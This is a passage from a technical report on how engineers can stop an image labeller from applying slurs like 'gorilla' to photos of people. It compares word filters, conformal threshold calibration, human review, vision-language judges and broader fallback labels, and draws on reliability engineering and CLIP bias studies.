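The regress argument can support two conclusions. The first is that no finite chain of detectors gives certainty. This follows from step 5, since there could always be a photograph that every check in the chain gets wrong. But this conclusion is weak, because a conditional rule only requires the chance of a harmful error to be below a limit.

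The other conclusion, that no finite chain of detectors is good enough, is much stronger and doesn't follow from step 5. Whether it is true depends on the label and on how often the whole chain fails.

Whether detectors can make a label safe enough to show depends on the label. In the earlier example, the labeller wrongly put "gorilla" and "dog" each on 100 photographs of people a day, and the limit was one harmful use in a million. Suppose those photographs have the same mix of easy, hard and uncatchable cases as the 500 above. A single trigger detector then leaves 16 harmful uses of "dog" among 28 million correct ones, or one in 1.75 million, so "dog" meets the limit without any monitor. For "gorilla", even an endless chain of detectors leaves 4 harmful uses among at most 7,000 correct ones, or about one in 1,750, so adding detectors can never bring it within the limit.

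## Ways to end the chain of detectors

The regress continues only while each new check is another model that has to interpret the picture. A few lines of code can check a list of tags for the word "gorilla" without interpreting the picture, so the result is exact however dark or strange the photograph is. Deleting the word wherever it appears therefore ends the chain after one step, although it also deletes every correct use.

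### A filter simple enough to be perfect

Safety engineers have worked out how far to trust such a simple check. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers systems in which either of two channels can ensure safety by itself. The problem came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim it has no faults, so regulators could expect only that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 emergencies. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

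Let p_A be the chance that the main channel fails in a given emergency, and p_B the chance that the backup's design has any fault. Littlewood and Rushby prove that

chance that the whole system fails ≤ p_A × p_B

The proof has three steps:

1. A perfect backup never fails, so the system can fail only if the main channel fails and the backup has a fault.
2. Assume the worst, which is that a faulty backup fails every time the main channel does.
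3. Whether the backup has a fault depends on its design and doesn't change from one emergency to the next. A failure of the main channel in one emergency therefore doesn't make a fault in the backup any likelier, and the two probabilities multiply.

Multiplying two ordinary failure rates is wrong because it ignores the covariance that makes m_h higher than m. The covariance doesn't matter if the backup is perfect, because a perfect backup handles hard emergencies as well as easy ones.

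In a photo app, the labeller is the main channel and the word filter is the backup. The filter is perfect if it blocks the word "gorilla" for every possible photograph. Engineers can make a strong case that it is perfect, because the code is short and someone can read all 1,200 tags in the vocabulary in an afternoon. They can even delete the entry from the vocabulary, so the labeller cannot produce it. If the labeller makes a harmful mistake on one in a million photographs of people, and there is a 1% chance that the filter has a fault, the chance that such a mistake gets through on any one of these photographs is at most 0.000001 × 0.01, or one in 100 million.

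With 500 million photographs of people a day, the filter would let through an average of 5 harmful labels a day, the same as a trigger detector with an m_h of 1%. But the detector would let through about 5 every day, whereas the filter has a 99% chance of never letting any through and a 1% chance of letting through up to 500 a day. Engineers would also discover a faulty filter quickly, because they can search all the displayed tags for the word.

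A learned person detector can't get credit in this way. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a single failure in testing refutes a claim of perfection. Person detectors have known misses, so p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than p_A. The detector may still stop most harmful labels, but engineers have to measure m_h to find out. *Modeling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a detector that misses a few per cent of people is hardly quasi-perfect either.

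### When the filter works and the insult still appears

The two channels can also share a fault, such as a misunderstanding of what the system is supposed to prevent. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term C to the bound:

chance that the whole system fails ≤ C + p_A × p_B

In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, for a total of 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, and improving either channel wouldn't reduce that half.

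For a word filter, C covers mistakes in the specification. The list may contain "gorilla" but not "gorillas", or only the English word. The filter may also work correctly but be in the wrong place. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005, because the tanks supplying them had run dry while other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate component monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check something directly related to the safety of the whole system, rather than whether one component meets its specification.

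A photo app can check the words about to appear on the screen, whichever part of the software they come from. A filter on album titles does not filter search results. In 2015, search in Google's photo app could still return wrong photographs after the app had stopped making "gorilla" albums.

Captions cause a more serious problem. The filter can still detect exactly when a caption contains "gorilla", but a caption without the word, such as "A large hairy animal sits on a bench", can be just as insulting. Wang and colleagues add that any list of words goes out of date as the language changes. WordNet, the dictionary database they used for their own lists, lacks many words that people use for themselves, such as "non-binary" and "genderqueer". They also warn that some words are harmful only in certain contexts or from certain speakers, so banning them can erase the people who use them about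 themselves.

Engineers could have a language model check each caption for insults. But a caption describing a large hairy animal is fair for a photo of a gorilla and degrading for a photo of a woman, so the text alone isn't enough to judge it. The model would have to process the image too, which would make it another perception model with failures that nobody can list.

Another option is to build captions only from approved words and sentence patterns, much like Facebook's 2016 tag list with some grammar added. This limits the possible captions enough for people to review the patterns, but the captions lose much of the detail that makes them useful.

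### A threshold with a guarantee

Instead of looking for a check that never fails, engineers can set a fallible detector's threshold so that it fails rarely enough. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a way to do this that works with any model, even a poor one. For a trigger detector, it goes like this:

1. Collect n photographs that played no part in training. Here they are photographs of people that the labeller would label harmfully. These are the calibration photographs.
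2. For each photograph and each possible person threshold, record a loss of 1 if the harmful label would appear and 0 if the rule would withhold it.
3. Start with a high threshold and lower it gradually, which makes the rule stricter. The loss on any one photograph can then fall from 1 to 0 but never rise again.
4. At each threshold, calculate the average loss, called the observed risk. Stop at the first threshold where n/(n+1) × observed risk + 1/(n+1) is no higher than the target.
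5. If no threshold qualifies, use the strictest setting, which withholds the label from every photograph.

If the harmful label would appear on k of the n photographs, the observed risk is k/n, and the expression in step 4 simplifies to (k + 1)/(n + 1). The table shows an invented example with 999 calibration photographs. The target is 7%, the break-even miss rate between the conditional rule and deletion from earlier in this report.

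| Person threshold | Harmful labels that would appear (k) | (k + 1)/(n + 1) | Meets the target? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 120 | 12.1% | no |
| 0.4 | 88 | 8.9% | no |
| 0.3 | 64 | 6.5% | yes |
| 0.2 | 41 | 4.2% | yes |

The engineer uses 0.3, because 0.2 would cause more false alarms without being necessary.

The extra 1 in the formula counts the next photograph as a failure in advance. If that photograph and the 999 others come from the same source, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss on the new one equals the average loss over all 1,000. The formula keeps that average within the target even if the new photograph is a failure.

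The guarantee works well in experiments. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 4,000 COCO photographs to calibrate a labeller meant to miss no more than 10% of the objects in a picture. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, it missed 9.96% on average. The guarantee requires the test photographs to resemble the calibration photographs, and dividing the data randomly ensured that they did.

### One in a million needs a million photographs

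A target of 10% is far above the limit of one harmful use in a million. To meet that limit, engineers would calibrate on a random sample of photographs to which the labeller gives the listed word. Even if none of them led to a harmful label (k = 0), the formula would give 1/(n + 1), which meets the limit only if n is at least 999,999. With fewer photographs, the method goes to step 5 and withholds the label everywhere, which amounts to deleting it.

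A million photographs is still fewer than the 3 million or so that a tester needed earlier to be 95% confident of the same limit. The conformal guarantee needs fewer because it is weaker. It holds on average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. The ratio is also about three to one for easier targets. A conformal guarantee that m_h averages below 7% takes 14 harmful cases without a miss, compared with 42 for 95% confidence.

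An average miss rate can also hide a high rate for one group. Engineers can calibrate separately on photographs of each group, such as children or dark-skinned people, and use the strictest threshold that any group needs. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that taking the strictest of several thresholds keeps all the risks within their targets. However, each group needs enough calibration photographs, and harmful cases are already hard to find.

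The method also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss. Deleting tags meets this requirement, but rewriting captions does not, because a stricter setting might replace a correct "gorilla" with "person". Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when this requirement fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two proposed repairs. The first assigns each photograph its worst loss at the current setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can be very pessimistic, because a photograph that goes wrong only at the strictest setting counts as a failure at every setting. The second applies the same correction to the average loss over all photographs. It is less pessimistic, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of calibration photographs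 approaches infinity.

### Do new photographs still resemble the old ones?

People's photographs change, and the guarantee weakens when they do. The relevant measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a general bound that adds up one such distance for every calibration photograph, which can make it useless when there are a million of them. If the calibration photographs are independent draws from one source and the new photograph is an independent draw from another, a simpler bound applies:

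expected loss ≤ target + distance between the two sources

Even this bound is useful only when the mix of photographs changes very little. Suppose a new face-distorting camera filter starts appearing in one photograph in 10,000. The distance is then up to 0.0001, a hundred times the target of one in a million. If every photograph with the filter led to a harmful label, the risk would rise from 1 in a million to about 101 in a million. The real increase would probably be much smaller, but the guarantee would no longer rule out one this large.

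Engineers who know how much more common each kind of photograph has become can reweight the calibration photographs to match. They can't do this for a kind that the calibration set doesn't contain, and somebody has to notice the new kind first. If engineers assign that job to a model that looks for unfamiliar pictures, they are relying on a monitor again, and the regress continues.

The regress stops if people regularly check a fresh random sample instead of adding another detector. This catches a change late, and only if the sample is large enough, but nobody has to foresee what the change will be.

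### Asking a person

A person who looks at a photograph before the label appears can recognise an insult that isn't on any list. Whether a company can afford this depends on how many photographs get the label. In the earlier example, the labeller puts "gorilla" on 10,000 photographs of real gorillas and 100 of people each day. At five seconds a photograph, checking them all takes about 14 hours, or two people's working day. Checking the 40 million photographs labelled "dog" would take about 7,000 people, and all 1 billion photographs about 174,000. Human review is therefore cheapest for the rare words that detectors can't make safe.

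But the reviewers would have to be extremely accurate. To keep harmful uses of "gorilla" to one in a million, they could approve the label for no more than one in 10,000 of the people whom the labeller mistakes for gorillas. If they missed one in 100, one harmful label a day would get through among 10,000 correct ones, a hundred times the limit. A person is easy to tell from a gorilla, but 99 out of 100 photographs would show gorillas, and a bored reviewer might approve the hundredth without really looking. A company can measure how often this happens by mixing in test photographs for which it already knows the answer.

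People also write degrading descriptions. On COCO, Wang and colleagues found 178 insults that depend on who is in the picture, such as "girl" for a woman, in captions written by people, and 27 in those from the captioning system. Each picture had five human captions and only one from the system, so with one human caption per picture, the human count would be about 36. People also used "female" as a noun for a woman in 33 captions, which the system never did.

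This is weak evidence about reviewers, because the caption writers were describing pictures, not checking them for insults. But it suggests that reviewers need clear instructions about which words degrade whom, since many people evidently see nothing wrong with "girl".

Review also takes time and reduces privacy. A day's delay matters little for a photo search, but a blind person who wants to know what a friend has just posted needs the description immediately. Many people would rather lose the label "gorilla" than have a stranger look through their family photographs.

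User reports avoid both problems, but they come only after someone has been insulted. Google removed "gorilla" from Jacky Alciné's app within 15 hours. At 500 harmful labels a day, about 310 more would have appeared in that time. Most people who complain don't get such a fast response, and some, like William Damien, have no way to complain.

Asking the owner to confirm the label doesn't work either, because the question "Is this a gorilla?" under a portrait is itself insulting. The app can instead let owners type the label themselves. It then never suggests "gorilla" but still finds zoo pictures that somebody has labelled by hand. This ends the chain without a detector or a reviewer, and the few people who want the label spend a few seconds typing it.

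### Judging the picture and the word together

Engineers can give a vision-language model the photograph and the proposed label, and ask whether the label is wrong or insulting for that photograph. This checks what matters directly, whereas a conditional rule checks only whether the photograph contains a person. A good model would keep "dog" for a dog on its owner's lap. It could also reject "jungle gym" for a concentration camp with nobody in the picture.

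Engineers can instead change the labeller so that it makes fewer harmful mistakes. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, made it very easy to add labels. It compares the embedding of a picture with the embeddings of written labels and picks the closest, so a developer can add a label by typing it.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced CLIP, describes a test in which the model sorted 10,000 pictures of faces from the FairFace dataset into 21 classes. Fourteen classes described men and women of seven racial groups, four were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan", and three were "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP put 4.9% of the faces in one of the four non-human classes.

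*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) broke this result down by group. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) repeated the test with a smaller version of CLIP and put each label in the phrase "a photo of a …". It also tested that version after extra training to reduce gender bias. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that each model put in a non-human class.

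| Group | Original test | Repeat with another version | Repeat after training against gender bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 14.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Indian | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Latino | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| East Asian | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The drop from 14.4% to 0.2% for Black faces could come from the different model, the different wording or both. Either way, a rate of harmful errors measured for one model with one set of labels may not hold after an update. The repeat still put 26.9% of white faces in the crime-related classes. The training against gender bias lowered that to 14.9% but slightly raised the share of Black and white faces in the non-human classes.

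These percentages are far higher than the one-in-a-million rate in the examples above, partly because CLIP had to choose one of the 21 classes for every face, whereas a photo app can leave a picture unlabeled.

### What one extra word did

In the original test, CLIP made the most mistakes on young people. It put 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9 and 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19 in a crime-related or non-human class. The 14 classes for people described men and women, so none fitted a child well. When OpenAI added the class "child", the figures fell to 4.3% and 14.7%.

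Adding one word made a large improvement without a trigger detector or retraining. But OpenAI added it only after noticing that the mistakes were mostly on children. For people in their twenties, the share fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%. Somebody would have to find out which words were missing for them, and nobody can list all the missing words in advance, just as nobody can list all the pictures a detector will miss.

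A labeller's training also affects how often it gives people harmful labels. In *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022) proposed a standard test for such labels, which include "gorilla", "swine", "slug" and "prison". The test takes a labeller's top five labels for each picture of a person and counts the picture if at least one of them is harmful and scores above a threshold. In their comparison, models that had learned from unfiltered internet pictures without labels made significantly fewer errors and had smaller gaps between groups than models that had learned from ImageNet's labels.

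The test by Goyal and colleagues counts the label "dog" as harmful on a set of cropped faces, where no dog could be in view, but not automatically on a set of everyday scenes, where someone may be holding one. For those scenes, they say a person has to look at the picture to decide. A model that judges picture and label together would have to make the same decision on its own.

Later tests aren't always comparable with the 2022 one. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) also uses the top five labels but counts a prediction as harmful only if most of them are harmful. A portrait of a woman labelled "gorilla", "face", "hair", "smile" and "shirt" would fail the 2022 test and pass the 2024 one, although she would see the same slur either way. The stricter 2022 test is the right one for a photo app.

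*Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (2025) tests CLIP on faces with labels such as "criminal", "liar" and "thief". A person detector is useless as a trigger for suppressing these words, because they only describe people. A judge that considers the word and the picture together could at least recognise that no photograph of a face is evidence that someone is a liar, but a filter could simply delete such words and lose almost nothing.

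### Does a judge escape the regress?

Whether a judge approves a label is a better test than whether a detector finds a person, but the judge is still a learned model, and nobody can list its failures in advance. The number of harmful labels that get past it is again N × p × h × m_h, where m_h is now the share of the labeller's harmful mistakes that the judge approves. If the judge is the same model as the labeller, it may well approve most of its own mistakes.

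A different model would do better, but recent results call for caution. In the tests by Hou and colleagues, a second vision-language model was also wrong on about half the questions the first got wrong. OpenAI's image generator produced fewer forbidden pictures in its thinking mode, but the filters missed a larger share of them. Neither result measures how well a model judges labels, so a direct test on a few hundred real harmful cases would be better evidence than both.

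Improving the labeller, unlike adding a trigger, can reduce harmful labels without losing correct ones. In the earlier example, a conditional rule with an m_h of 10% reduced 500 harmful labels a day to 50 and lost 15 million correct ones. A labeller that made a tenth as many harmful mistakes would also leave 50, but would lose no correct labels. Its makers would also need to measure only the labeller's error rate, and not the detector's error rate on the labeller's mistakes as well.

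The disadvantage of relying on a better labeller is that all the risk is then in one model. If an update makes the labeller worse, as a change of model or wording evidently can, nothing else prevents its mistakes from reaching the user. An engineer therefore has to test the labeller again after every update, on a sample large enough to reveal one-in-a-million errors.

### A broader word, or none

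A labeller that can't reliably tell a gorilla from a chimpanzee can use the label "ape" instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested an automatic version of this on ImageNet, whose classes form a tree up to 14 levels deep, with broad words above narrow ones. The method adds up the scores of all the classes under a broader word. If a picture scores 0.45 for "gorilla", 0.30 for "chimpanzee" and 0.15 for "orangutan", then "great ape" scores 0.90. The method moves up the tree until the label's score reaches a threshold set by conformal risk control.

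Each error was the number of steps between the chosen label and the nearest correct one, divided by the depth of the tree. The target was 0.05, or 0.7 of a step. With 30,000 pictures for calibration and 20,000 for testing, the average error was 0.0499.

This works well for apes but not for people whom the labeller mistakes for apes. Moving up the tree from "gorilla" leads to "great ape", "primate" and "animal". These labels are more likely to be correct, but all of them are still insulting on a portrait of a Black woman.

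A replacement label has to be harmless on every picture where the original might be wrong. "Outdoors" usually is, because it describes the scene and not the person, but it is much less useful, since a search for it returns a large share of the photo library. "Animal" is more useful, as Apple's users found when "monkey" stopped working, but it is unsafe because it would still be offensive if applied to a person.

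Replacing "gorilla" with "outdoors" or with nothing ends the chain if the software does it on every photograph, because this is unconditional removal. If the software replaces the label only when the labeller's confidence is low, that confidence becomes another detector. A portrait that wrongly scores 0.94 for "gorilla" then keeps the label because the score is high.

### When the broader word is the insult

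A broader word can be harmful even when it is true. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* gives the example of a system that tags dishes from the Global North by name but dishes from the Global South only as "food". That tag is unobjectionable on a single picture, but the pattern is harmful because it implies that only some people's cooking is worth naming.

A rule that falls back on a broader word when confidence is low can easily produce vaguer labels for subjects that are rare in the training data. A labeller trained on many pictures of pizza and few of jollof rice will be less confident about the rice and will label it "food" more often. The same can happen with people. The description "outdoors, bench" is harmless on its own, but if portraits of Black women get it while portraits of white women get "person, smiling, outdoors", the system is omitting the Black women from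 descriptions of their own portraits.

Leaving the picture without a label has the same problem and gives blind users even less information. A tester can look for the problem by comparing how often each group's pictures lose a specific label. This is much easier than measuring m_h because lost labels are common. If 20% of one group's dishes and 60% of another's get only "food", a few hundred photographs are enough to show the difference.

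The pattern also suggests when a broader word is acceptable. Replacing "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan" with "zoo" on every photograph treats all users alike and removes no label tied to anyone's identity, though "zoo" will be wrong for gorillas in the wild. Replacing "menorah" and "Torah" with "object" also treats all photographs of those items alike, but it singles out Jewish users if "Bible" and "Christmas tree" stay in the vocabulary.

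| Way to end the chain | What engineers have to trust | What users lose | What testers can measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the word from all output | That the list is complete and the filter covers everything on the screen | Every correct use of the word | Whether the word ever appears, exactly |
| Set the detector's threshold with conformal risk control | That new photographs resemble the calibration photographs | Correct labels on photographs of people, and more to false alarms | The average risk, down to about one in the number of calibration photographs |
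| Have people review labels or report them | The reviewers' attention and judgement | Privacy and time or, with reports, protection from the first insult | Reviewers' errors on test photographs with known answers |
| Judge picture and label together, or improve the labeller | A learned model that may change with every update | Few correct labels, if the model is good | Harmful errors in a random sample, if it is large enough |
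| Use a broader word or no label | That the replacement is harmless wherever the original might be wrong | Detail, and possibly more of it for some groups | How often each group loses a specific label |
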